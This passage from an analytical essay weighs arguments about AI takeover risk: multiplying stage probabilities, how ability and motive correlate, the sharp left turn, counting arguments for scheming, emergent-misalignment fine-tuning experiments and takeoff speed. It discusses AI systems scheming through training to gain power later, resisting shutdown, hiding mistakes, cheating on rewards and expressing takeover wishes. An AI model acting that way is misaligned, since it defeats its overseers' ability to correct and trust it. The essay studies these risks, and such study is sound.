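Carlsmith found this helpful but replied that humanity might well survive without all three conditions. For example, it might survive even if AI arrives within 20 years, and mediocre researchers might solve the problem if it is easy. If humanity always survives with all three conditions and has a 40% chance without them, the overall chance of survival is 53.5%. The low estimate of survival came mostly from treating the conditions as necessary, which is Yudkowsky's second error, made here in favor of pessimism.

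A shared cause can also support the optimists' case. If the three conditions were independent, they would all hold 22.5% of the time. If they tended to hold together, the figure could be as high as 50%, the probability of the least likely one. Positive correlation makes it more likely that all the conditions on a list are met, so it raises the risk when catastrophe requires them all and lowers it when survival does.

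*Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* applies the same point to a pessimistic argument, in a dialogue. Doomimir argues that perhaps two dozen things will change when AI systems become too powerful to correct, and that humans can't get them all right on the first try. Simplicia asks whether this is a multiple-stage fallacy. If 24 independent steps each have a 95% chance of success, the chance that all succeed is only 29%, and to reach 90% overall, each would need about 99.6%. The same argument would have "proved" that nobody could build an AI that makes good pictures, since it would have to get hands, birds, colours and composition right. Such systems exist, and those problems weren't independent.

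Doomimir doesn't answer, but a reader of the dialogue thinks the answer depends mainly on what we would learn from passing the earlier stages. If developers keep fixing problems only after they occur, their record gives us little hope that they will prevent the next one. If they have consistently prevented problems, or the systems have had few, there is more reason for hope. We could therefore assign quite different conditional probabilities for the next problem to two teams that have solved the same number.

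Adding the probabilities of alternative routes can also mislead. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that if we split an event into many mutually exclusive ways it could happen and slightly overestimate the probability of each, the sum can be far too high. If ten routes to catastrophe each have a true probability of 2%, the total is 20%, but someone who gives each route 5% will get 50%. People seldom write out such a sum and are more likely to say that the case for doom is "disjunctive", which leaves the overestimate implicit.

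### Many developers and many systems

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, had a related worry about its framing. Lifland thinks we should ask how likely humanity is to reach a "win condition", a term strategy board game players use for a position from which they would be fairly confident of winning. With AI, that would be a position in which hardly anyone could still deploy a system that disempowers people. Carlsmith's premises instead lead readers to imagine one system, or one group of systems, causing a catastrophe. That makes it easy to forget how many developers there may be, and it makes very high probabilities feel overconfident even when they are warranted. Lifland's own credences for the six premises multiply to 30%.

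Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether humanity reaches a state where nobody deploys such systems, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future would involve too many other issues, such as people misusing well-aligned AI. Lifland answered that we can ask which states would be stable enough to avoid catastrophe without asking whether they are ideal.

The number of developers matters most if their failures are independent. If each of twenty developers has a 5% chance of releasing a catastrophic system, and the chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If the developers all use the same methods and either all succeed or all fail, the chance is only 5%. But if they all fail, nobody has a safe system to defend against the catastrophic ones.

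Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, expected doom only if many AI systems deceived people in a correlated way over a long period, or if there was a "foom", in which one system rapidly becomes far more capable than everything else. Aschenbrenner argued that misaligned agents are already common and that competition generally keeps them in check. Amazon's aims, for example, aren't quite humanity's, but society mostly manages to direct the company towards useful ends. A dangerous AI system would likewise face other AI systems, including ones that people had told to fight it.

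Carlsmith replied that many systems could be misaligned at once for the obvious reason that nobody had worked out how to align them. The systems wouldn't have to deceive people in the same way, let alone collaborate, and no single system would have to take over. Similarly, no individual human rules the world and humans constantly compete with each other, but chimpanzees still have no say in what happens to them.

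If Carlsmith is right, estimates of both ability and motive depend on progress on alignment. If nobody knows how to align advanced systems, more of them will have takeover motives. Together, they will also be better able to overpower humanity, because people will have no equally capable AI they can trust to help. Aschenbrenner's point still partly holds, since humans might hold out with narrower tools, control of computer chips and existing armies. Carlsmith thought such advantages would probably help only temporarily if AI systems kept improving.

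### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

A more recent dispute shows how hard it is to tell whether someone has conditioned properly. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone. The estimate has five stages, each of which could prevent the catastrophe.

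| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does, if the earlier ones don't | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training gives them safe goals. | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods give them safe goals. | 70% | 8.1% |
| A frightening near-miss leads people to shut them down. | 60% | 3.2% |
| They aren't able to defeat humanity. | 20% | 2.6% |

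Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused Bentham's Bulldog of the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated this objection, writing in the review that each probability assumes the earlier safeguards have failed, and that people can also err by multiplying too little. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) discusses this opposite error, which is real when the steps are independent. Ten independent steps that each have a 90% chance of success will all succeed only about 35% of the time, lower than many people would guess.

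Harms answered that people can say they have conditioned on the earlier stages without having done it. Bentham's Bulldog is optimistic at the third stage partly because developers can shape an AI's drives with reinforcement learning. But anyone estimating the third stage has already assumed that this training failed to produce safe goals, so Harms says that Bentham's Bulldog counts the same evidence twice.

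This is the most convincing of Harms's criticisms. If ordinary training fails, a likely reason is that alignment is hard, which would also make better methods less likely to work. If their chance of working is then 40% instead of 70%, the total risk doubles from 2.6% to 5.2%. If the chance of a timely shutdown is also 30% instead of 60%, the total rises to about 9%.

Harms also objects to taking an "outside view" of each stage, that is, giving it a moderate probability because experts disagree. Suppose we said that humanity must survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and gave every year a reasonable-sounding 99% chance of survival. The chance of doom would then be 63%. Using the same 99% for every year is a mistake because a world that had survived superintelligence for 60 years would probably be fairly safe, so the risk in year 61 should be much lower.

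Another of Harms's arguments is weaker. To reject the 60% chance of a shutdown, Harms divides it into five requirements: the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, band together, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80% each, these multiply to 33%. Harms is using Bentham's Bulldog's own method to argue against him, but the requirements aren't independent. Governments alarmed enough to band together and win a fight against an AI would be unusually willing to ban it afterwards. By Harms's own standards, 33% may be too low.

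Harms would replace the five stages with two: we might not build superintelligence, and if we do, it might be fine. Having fewer stages leaves fewer chances to forget to condition each probability on the earlier stages. But "it might be fine" covers both worlds where AI systems don't want to take over and worlds where they can't, so anyone estimating its probability still has to decide whether ability and motive are correlated.

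## How deep learning generalizes

Ability and motive could both depend on how far the results of training carry over to situations it never covered. A model's skills and its values may carry over to different degrees, as they did in the agent that gathered keys and ignored the chests.

Suppose a company trains an AI to manage a hospital's supplies and to report its own mistakes. The company then puts the AI in charge of a port, although its training included nothing about ports.

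| | Values carry over | Values don't carry over |
|---|---|---|
| **Skills carry over** | It runs the port well and reports its mistakes. Ability is high and motive is unlikely. | It runs the port well and hides its mistakes. Ability is high and motive is more likely. |
| **Skills don't carry over** | It runs the port badly and says so. Ability is low and motive is unlikely. | It runs the port badly and hides it. Motive is more likely, but the system is too weak for it to matter much. |

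The table simplifies in two ways. First, poor generalization of skills doesn't limit ability permanently, because the company could also train the AI on ports and any other work it wanted done. Second, values that carry over make a takeover motive unlikely only if they were good to begin with. If the hospital had unknowingly rewarded the AI for hiding its mistakes well, it would be better if that behavior didn't carry over to other settings.

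### Soares's case that skills carry further

Soares (2022) argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that an AI's skills will generalize much further than its values. He predicts that some team will eventually build an AI that generalizes well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, without explicit training for its most impressive feats, and that this single system will threaten the whole world. He expects its good behaviour to prove shallow at about the same time, and calls this the sharp left turn. Soares expects capability to rise suddenly, but his claim about values doesn't strictly depend on that, because skills could also outpace values over a decade.

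His main analogy is with human evolution, and it has five premises:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, much as a training algorithm favours whatever scores well.
2. The intelligence that evolved in this way worked far outside the conditions that produced it. People reached the moon without many generations of bad rocket engineers dying out first.
3. The motives that evolved weren't a desire to pass on genes. They were things like hunger and lust, which served the purpose well enough at the time.
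4. When people became able to understand genetic fitness, they kept their old desires and invented condoms.
5. AI training is enough like natural selection that we should expect its results to follow the same pattern.

Soares also has an explanation that doesn't depend on evolution. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because the same logic and the same physical world lie behind all of them. He compares good thinking to a well that systems slide into from many starting points. But a system that thinks well could have almost any goal, and no similar well pulls its goals towards ours. Yudkowsky's version is that reality "hits back" at a false belief, because predictions based on it fail, but nothing corrects a goal that produces good behaviour in every training case and bad behaviour elsewhere.

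Soares then argues that stronger skills will damage trained values. He imagines a company called OpenMind that easily trains its AI to let certain people shut it down. Once the AI can plan well in unfamiliar fields, it can work out that being shut down would interfere with nearly anything it tries to do. Soares expects this reason to resist to outweigh the trained habit of accepting shutdown. This would be within-system dependence between ability and motive, in addition to any correlation that comes from uncertainty about how networks generalize.

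It's hard to say what evidence would count against this view. Soares isn't reassured by the fact that language models answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. Chimps follow human cues better than squirrels do, he says, but a smarter chimp wouldn't be any more likely to give up its hunger drive for the sake of genetic fitness. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind. Seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn might too, but he can't say in advance which thresholds. He admits that people who are sceptical now will therefore probably stay sceptical until it is too late. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar complaint about his and Yudkowsky's book, arguing that it offers an extended metaphor about evolution when it needs a testable theory.

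### Is evolution a good analogy for training?

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) is the best-known criticism of the fifth premise. Pope thinks human abilities took off because humans eased an unusual bottleneck in passing on what they learned. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Most animals' learning is lost when they die. Once humans could teach their children, some of it survived. Even if only one part in 10,000 did, culture would have accumulated information about 100,000 times faster than genes.

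AI developers have no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than spreading it over millions of short-lived learners and discarding what each one learns. Pope says that if one carmaker's cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps, other carmakers would learn nothing from this about the safety of their own cars.

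Pope also denies that humans are an example of values failing to carry over to a new environment. Modern people learned their values in the modern world, so ancient and modern humans are like two systems trained separately on different data. Comparing them doesn't show how a single trained system will behave in a new environment.

Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects no catastrophic conflict between any technique and any advance. Training on human feedback, for example, should still work after developers find a more efficient size for their models. Pope is more worried about AI systems that repeatedly refine their own training data, since models get their values largely from data. But the eleven advances are all fairly modest engineering, and a technique that keeps working after all of them could still fail in an AI that has begun to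 work out new fields for itself, which is the case Soares cares about.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because it excludes any case whose mechanism we understand and don't find in AI. A commenter on Pope's essay objects more specifically that the bottleneck doesn't explain why human abilities jumped again with farming, long after culture had begun.

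Pope's arithmetic weakens evolution as evidence that AI capability will rise suddenly. It has less effect on the argument about the well, because evolution is only an illustration there.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy and offers another. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) imagines a designer called Ev who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. Ev gives them brains that learn during life, and innate drives such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain. She tests small groups in Africa and adjusts the design until it works. She then leaves and returns in 2025 to find birth control, ice cream, video games, and people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them.

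Ev is like a programmer who chooses an AI's learning method and rewards, so much of Pope's objection doesn't apply to the story. The world her creations made surprised her. People kept generating ideas, discarding the bad ones and building on the rest, which kept giving them options Ev had never tested. Their knowledge stayed good because they could correct it through experiments and checks for consistency, but nothing equivalent kept their behaviour in line with what Ev wanted.

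Other writers, including Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, think Ev should be fairly pleased, because humans haven't gone extinct, most still want children, and their descendants may settle the universe. Byrnes answers that we can't tell from the story whether Ev is pleased, because many different original aims would have led her to the same design. We can tell only that she is surprised, and AI developers might not like the ways their systems surprise them.

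Unlike Ev, developers don't have to go away for 100,000 years, and Byrnes thinks much of the disagreement is about this difference. If people check an AI's work at every step, its values need to generalize only to situations it can reach between checks. Optimists often picture the way people use chatbots today, while pessimists picture an AI that runs a company or a research programme for years. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic, partly because an AI that has to wait for human approval is much less useful.

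### Millidge's case that values carry further

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues the opposite of Soares's claim in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Millidge reasons that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so an AI's understanding of what people value should stay ahead of its ability to act.

Millidge gives several reasons for thinking that judging outcomes is easier than achieving them. When developers train a language model on human ratings, the part that predicts the ratings is often a small addition to a much larger model, and it works well without much effort. In mathematics, checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. Young children know very well what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. Uncertainty is also easier for a judge to handle, because a judge who isn't sure about an outcome can assume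 it is bad and usually do fine. An agent who isn't sure how to build a bridge can't build it by assuming the worst. Byrnes offers an example on Millidge's behalf, saying that he himself is firmly against making a super-plague even though he has no idea how to make one.

All of this supports the claim that capable AI systems will understand human values. But takeover motive depends on what a system pursues, and a system can understand values without pursuing them, just as a con artist can understand a victim's wishes. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes this point about training. It argues that networks tend towards simple solutions, which helps clever behaviour generalize much more than good behaviour. On this view, understanding values is another skill, and the main danger isn't that an AI will misunderstand what its supervisors want.

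Millidge concedes part of this. He says he doesn't fully understand how to get values into a system that acts partly from trained habit, and that a powerful system trained directly against a weaker judge might find and exploit the judge's mistakes. Understanding still matters to motive, because a model that reliably recognizes bad outcomes can supply the rewards for training another one. Developers with good judges therefore have a better chance of producing good motives, but they also have to keep the judge more capable than the system it is judging.

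### Counting arguments

Soares and Millidge both make claims about which solutions training favours, out of the enormous number that would score well. Counting arguments address this question by comparing how many solutions of each kind there are. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form: if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect Ys, we will probably get an X.

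In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith applies this to schemers, AIs that behave well in training to gain power later. An AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because passing training first would help it pursue that goal later. So there are "more" schemers that score well, and other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

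In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn to add. Caballero and colleagues trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two four-digit numbers. The number of ways to answer all 100 million sums while getting those 992 right has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of these ways give nonsense on the other sums, but the network generalized to sums it hadn't seen.

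Networks tend to generalize well even though they could fit their training data without doing so. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately searched for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. They found many, often very close to the good networks that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training somehow avoids them. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't give every solution the same probability just because we don't know which one training will produce, any more than we can assume a die is as likely to land on a corner as on a face.

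They also reject the idea that a mind has a slot that any goal could fill, which Soares's well metaphor seems to require. Keeping skills separate from goals is inefficient, because the system has to retain knowledge that its actual goal never uses. Ordinary training should instead produce a set of habits that may or may not be useful to describe as a goal. Suppose a hospital's AI generates many plans for an operation and chooses the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell the staff to clean the room forever and never operate. But it wouldn't blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, because nothing in the second program's training would give such a plan an especially good score.

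Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, which is much too confident. They have shown that counting solutions alone is a poor way to predict what training will produce, but a bad argument for scheming isn't evidence against it. Their other reasons, such as networks' tendency to learn functions that don't change sharply with small changes in input, are brief and untested on this question. Even if a network learns only a bundle of habits, those habits can together lead it to seek power.

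In the comments on their essay, Byrnes explains why the comparison with addition fails. Any sensible count gives more weight to simpler solutions, so it correctly predicts that networks will learn to add, because a rule that gets 992 sums right and the rest wrong is far more complicated than addition. But a schemer's goal can be simple, and training can't expose it through wrong answers, because a schemer gives the right answers whatever its goal is. Byrnes grants that deceiving people takes extra computation, since the system must track both the truth and its story, and that this counts somewhat against scheming.

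Another commenter describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. It learned to go right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this, although countless strange rules would have fitted those levels equally well. So fairly little data may be enough to teach the intended goal when the data distinguishes that goal from a rival. But an agent that understood it was in training could have collected the coins whatever its goal, and we could no longer infer that goal from the data. Counting arguments therefore have little force for systems too simple to play along, and more for systems capable of it.

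### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on emergent misalignment give more direct evidence about how far values carry over. In these experiments, researchers fine-tune a language model that already behaves well, which means training it further on a small, specialized set of examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security holes. When they asked it about subjects unrelated to code, it sometimes recommended violence or said it wanted to take over the world, but a version they fine-tuned on secure code did not.

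About 20% of the answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers had picked because they produced interesting behaviour, compared with 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They fine-tuned each open model twice on secure code and twice on insecure code, with different random starting conditions, and had it complete 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One large model fine-tuned on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model fine-tuned on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

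GPT-4o again became worse on every test. But only two of the 12 open models became significantly worse after training on insecure code in both runs: DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the two largest chat models. Across all 13 models, larger ones tended to show a stronger effect (correlation 0.67). Models that behaved better initially also tended to deteriorate more.

If larger models are generally more capable, the correlation with size is a worrying sign that more capable systems generalize more broadly from narrow training. But the correlation is based on 13 models, and the size of one is a third-party estimate.

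The effect also appeared late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the models throughout training and looked for the last one that did not behave significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, this copy had already learned at least 90% of the skill of writing insecure code. Stopping early therefore preserved most of the skill while avoiding most of the bad behaviour. This is encouraging for developers who know which behaviour to look for, though a change too small for the test to detect could have begun earlier.

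Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples can also make its answers to other questions harmful. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 822 questions from real chatbot users. The more a model's internal activity on a question differed from its activity on the harmful training examples, both measured before fine-tuning, the less harmful its answer tended to be afterwards. The average correlation was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data, compared with about −0.07 for the original models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning helps to predict which of its answers will go wrong afterwards.

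Li and colleagues also rewrote the training examples in other formats without changing their content. For instance, they turned bad medical advice into computer functions, and insecure code into answers to requests for advice. Examples written as code produced about half as much misalignment on average as the same material written as advice or chat, which are closer in form to the test questions. This looks much like the way skills generalize, with a strong effect on inputs similar to the training data and a weaker effect on less similar ones.

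Li and colleagues argue against the popular explanation that fine-tuning brings out a villainous character the model can already play. When they simply instructed models to be evil, the harmfulness of the answers showed no trend with distance. They also compared the internal changes that came with misalignment in different fine-tuned versions of a model. The changes from bad medical advice and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). However, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five places in the network most important for misalignment were the same in every fine-tuned version tested. Both findings could be true, since the same parts of a network might do different things after different training.

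Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can also misbehave in very different ways, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 sets of harmful or odd examples, then tested them for eight sorts of bad behaviour with 3,202 questions, none of them on the subject of the training. Matching models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the misbehaviour, not the fine-tuning itself.

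This matters for takeover motive because a single misalignment score combines wanting power with being rude or making things up. The eight behaviours include deception and hostility to humans, but not seeking power. But Domingues and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control, while models trained on bad advice tend to recommend harmful things directly.

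### Which combination the experiments support

In the experiments, training on a few thousand pieces of code changed what some models said about friendship and human survival. So values can carry over to new situations, at least in large models and on questions not too far from the training. But the values that carried over were bad, and they displaced good ones that the developers had worked hard to instill. That doesn't fit Millidge's view that values are the robust part of a system.

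The results also do not show a sharp left turn, in which Soares predicts that an AI's values will fail because it has become much more capable. In these experiments, the models' values changed because researchers trained them on bad examples, without making them more capable. A closer test would use harmless training to make a model much more capable, then check its values in fields it had only just become able to handle.

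The evidence best fits the view that skills and values both carry over, though unevenly, and that what carries over depends heavily on the most recent training. This gives some support to the top row of the table, but it doesn't tell us which of the row's two cells we are in. Broad generalization helps developers if they can keep bad examples out of training, but it could spread bad behaviour to other tasks if their rewards sometimes favour cheating. Domingues and colleagues note that other researchers have produced emergent misalignment by rewarding models for cheating on harmless tasks.

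### How far skills carry over

Evidence about skills is just as uneven. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check the result, and on open-ended ones. Developers can train on verifiable tasks almost without limit, so the chasm implies that the resulting skills do not carry over everywhere.

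Their main evidence is a test with two unpublished papers on AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 of model use and web access, and asked for a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

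The agents failed mostly at deciding what to do. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course after that, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Over dozens of rounds of revision, AI reviewers never recommended accepting the papers, and they found many of the faults human reviewers found later. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats. This fits Millidge's claim that judging is easier than doing. It fits less well with the hope that good judgement will guide what a system does, because the agents had the reviewers' judgement and it made little difference to their work.

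Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one test with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Stronger models have come out since, and the researchers plan to test some of them.

There is also evidence that what models learn transfers broadly. Byrnes notes that when OpenAI and others began training models to reason on problems with known answers, the models also got better at new scientific and mathematical problems, though he had heard that they got slightly worse at poetry. One of Belrose and Pope's commenters points out that chatbots follow instructions in languages that their instruction-following training didn't include. The engineering that Kirgis and colleagues' agents managed was for research questions whose answers weren't yet public, so the agents can't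 have copied it from the finished papers.

AI systems have also had papers accepted after blind review, including one at a major language conference in 2025 that humans helped prepare. Kirgis and colleagues don't put much weight on this because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. They add that a different committee would have rejected about half of the papers accepted by one leading AI conference.

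Trained skills carry over well within engineering and mathematics, but less well to work where nobody can say precisely what success is. Soares's scenario requires skills to carry over to that kind of work, since an AI can't master a new science without judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Other routes to takeover might not require this. Breaking into a computer system, for example, is a verifiable task, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. A chasm between verifiable and open-ended work would therefore lower estimates of ability by less than it first seems, and it could close if developers find a way to train AIs on open-ended work.

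### Why this crux has no obvious sign

Strong generalization raises estimates of takeover ability, because a system that can handle unfamiliar situations is harder to stop. Its effect on motive depends on the values that training gives the system. If the system generalizes strongly, those values, whether good or bad, will still be in place when it meets its first real chance to take power.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that skills and values both generalize strongly. They put the probability that AI is able to take over at 0.7 if so and 0.3 if not. If generalization is weak, they put the probability that AI is motivated to take over at 0.4, since they can't predict what a system will pursue in new situations. If generalization is strong, they put that probability at 0.1 if developers have trained the right values and 0.8 if they haven't.

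| Chance that developers train the right values | Motive if generalization is strong | Ability × motive, from overall averages | True joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.24 | 0.160 | 0.144 |
| 30% | 0.59 | 0.248 | 0.267 |

If someone thinks developers have more than about a 57% chance of training the right values, takeover ability and motive are negatively correlated for them, and multiplying their overall estimates of the two slightly overstates the risk. Below about 57%, the correlation is positive and the product slightly understates the risk. But someone who agrees with Soares that strong skills will break good values anyway should put the probability of motive near 0.8 whenever skills generalize strongly. For them, the correlation is positive however well developers do their job.

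## Whether capability arrives in sharp jumps

Soares expects AI systems to quite suddenly become able to master unfamiliar fields, leaving people little time to fix the systems' goals. If he is right about the suddenness, estimates of both takeover ability and takeover motive may need to rise. But sudden AI progress can mean several things, and these don't all affect the two estimates in the same way.

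### Jumps, takeoffs, explosions and thresholds

A sharp jump takes capability far above its earlier trend, over a short time or after a small change in inputs such as computing power. A fast takeoff is a short passage from human-level to far superhuman AI, and it may or may not include a sharp jump. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, producing better AI systems that speed it up further. People also call this FOOM, especially when they imagine it running very quickly. In a threshold effect, capability rises smoothly but its consequences change suddenly.

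A river can flood a town in comparable ways.

| | AI | River |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp jump | Capability rises far above its earlier trend. | A dam bursts upstream, and the water rises four metres in ten minutes. |
| Fast takeoff | AI goes from human-level to far superhuman in a short time. | Heavy rain raises the water four metres overnight. |
| Intelligence explosion | Better AI speeds up the research that improves AI. | Water pouring through a gap in the bank widens the gap, so more water pours through. |
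| Threshold effect | Capability rises smoothly until AI can do something that matters a great deal. | The water rises a centimetre an hour until it tops the flood wall. |

An intelligence explosion could cause a fast takeoff without any sharp jump in capability, or it could run slowly if each round of improvement took years. A threshold effect, in which AI can overpower humanity once its capability passes a certain level, could occur even if capability grew slowly and smoothly. Slow growth would give people plenty of warning if they knew that level, but nobody knows what it is.

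MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Such rapid progress wouldn't have to include a jump. Thorstad thinks there is too little evidence that AI will become many times more intelligent than the smartest human within months or years, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He doubts sustained rapid growth, which doesn't rule out a single jump followed by slower progress.

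### Collier's correction

*More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the book's near-certainty of doom depends on fast takeoff, which the book hardly defends. Collier defines fast takeoff as AI progressing "rapidly and sharply" from subhuman to superhuman on most or all intellectual tasks, which conflates speed with sharpness. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes an earlier wording, in which she said the book assumes that existing AI is too unlike "the thing on the other side of FOOM" for current research to be relevant.

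Harms replied that the book's argument doesn't need FOOM. In its takeover story, an AI called Sable can't improve itself much until well after it has disempowered humanity. Collier agreed that her wording was inaccurate. Some of her drafts had distinguished FOOM, an intelligence explosion, fast takeoff and radical discontinuity, but in the end she used the most extreme term. She still thought the book needed a "pretty radical discontinuity" between earlier systems and the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans at a wide range of mental tasks).

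Evidence against one of these claims may not be evidence against the other. If AI turned out to be little help with AI research, FOOM would be unlikely, but a new training method could still produce a jump. A smooth trend also doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Harms gives the example of *AI 2027*, a scenario that extrapolates existing trends and arrives at an intelligence explosion that kills everyone.

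*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* also distinguishes the problems caused by a fast takeoff from those caused by a discontinuous one. A fast takeoff gives society little time to respond or coordinate. A discontinuous takeoff could make AI too capable for existing safety measures in a single step, and could stop developers from using each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, which works best when the two generations are similar. Continuity is therefore useful even if takeoff is fast.

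### From jumps to takeover ability

Whether AI systems could overpower humanity depends on how strong they are relative to everything people could use against them. Collier says there isn't an IQ at which a system becomes capable of world domination, because the result also depends on how humans and other AI systems respond. She expects a wide range of capability in which AI exceeds human experts but still can't take over on its own. For instance, biologists she spoke to were very sceptical that an AI could do the bioengineering described in takeover stories without many slow experiments.

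A jump could carry a system through this range before anyone had time to respond. Suppose one company's new system is three years of ordinary progress ahead of its rivals' systems. No other AI is strong enough to help contain it, and everyone's defences are designed for weaker systems. If the same progress had taken three years, rival companies would probably have similar systems by then, and banks and software companies would have had those years to fix the weaknesses that such systems exploit.

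A jump would also leave less time for frightening failures. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 60% chance that a near-miss leads people to shut AI down. That estimate depends on some dangerous system being strong enough to scare people but too weak to take over. If capability jumps over that range, there may be no near-miss.

A jump's effect on takeover ability depends on where the jump starts and ends. A jump from very weak AI to slightly less weak AI doesn't give any system the power to take over. If AI keeps improving for decades, some group of systems may eventually be able to overpower humanity even without a jump. How likely someone thinks jumps are should therefore affect their estimate for the first few years of advanced AI more than their estimate for the whole century.

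### From jumps to takeover motive

A jump in capability could affect motive by making training more likely to produce bad goals, or it might leave the goals unchanged and only make them harder to notice and correct. The post *three possibilities about AI alignment which are orthogonal to takeoff speed and timing* and an exchange in its comments help separate these two effects.

The post argues that the difficulty of alignment and the speed of takeoff are separate questions, and it considers three levels of difficulty:

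- Alignment by default: ordinary training produces good enough goals without special effort.
- Prosaic alignment: developers can find methods that work, but systems may be misaligned if nobody makes sure that developers use them.
- Provable alignment: only systems with a proof of safety are safe, and nobody currently knows how to build one.

What governments would have to do depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment happens by default, they mainly need rules that help people and AI systems cooperate. If it is prosaic, they have to ensure that every early advanced system goes through the right procedures. If it requires proof, they have to prevent nearly all attempts to build such systems. The faster the takeoff, the more of this work they have to do before it starts.

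A commenter replied that the difficulty of alignment and the speed of takeoff are correlated. A faster takeoff increases the practical difficulty because it leaves less time to solve the problem. The commenter thought that the intrinsic difficulty, which is how hard the problem would be however much time people had, was also correlated with speed. Pessimists such as Yudkowsky expect a single discovery both to make AI capabilities generalize much further and to break whatever had kept the AI correctable. People also use human evolution to argue for both claims, since our ancestors' abilities grew suddenly and we then stopped serving evolution's "goal".

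The commenter added that logic or physics probably determines how difficult alignment is, so the difficulty may not have been able to be different. But we don't know how difficult it is, so several answers remain possible as far as we know, and that uncertainty is enough for correlation across possible worlds.

The link with intrinsic difficulty is the weaker of the two. Suppose two companies train AI systems on the same data with the same rewards, and one system improves steadily while the other improves mostly in the final week. We have no reason to expect the second system to have worse goals unless whatever caused its late improvement also changed its goals. Collier likewise isn't convinced that a single process will give AI both superhuman technical ability and superhuman long-term planning, or that either will be correlated with power-seeking. So a person should infer worse goals from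 a jump only if they think its cause also makes goals worse, for example because a new AI paradigm produces less human-like goals.

The link with practical difficulty doesn't require such a view. Takeover risk depends on the goals a system has when it is able to take over, and people may have corrected its earlier goals by then. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of a sharp jump. They think training has a 50% chance of producing bad goals with or without a jump, but that people are much less likely to correct those goals in time if there is one.

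| | Sharp jump | No sharp jump | Average |
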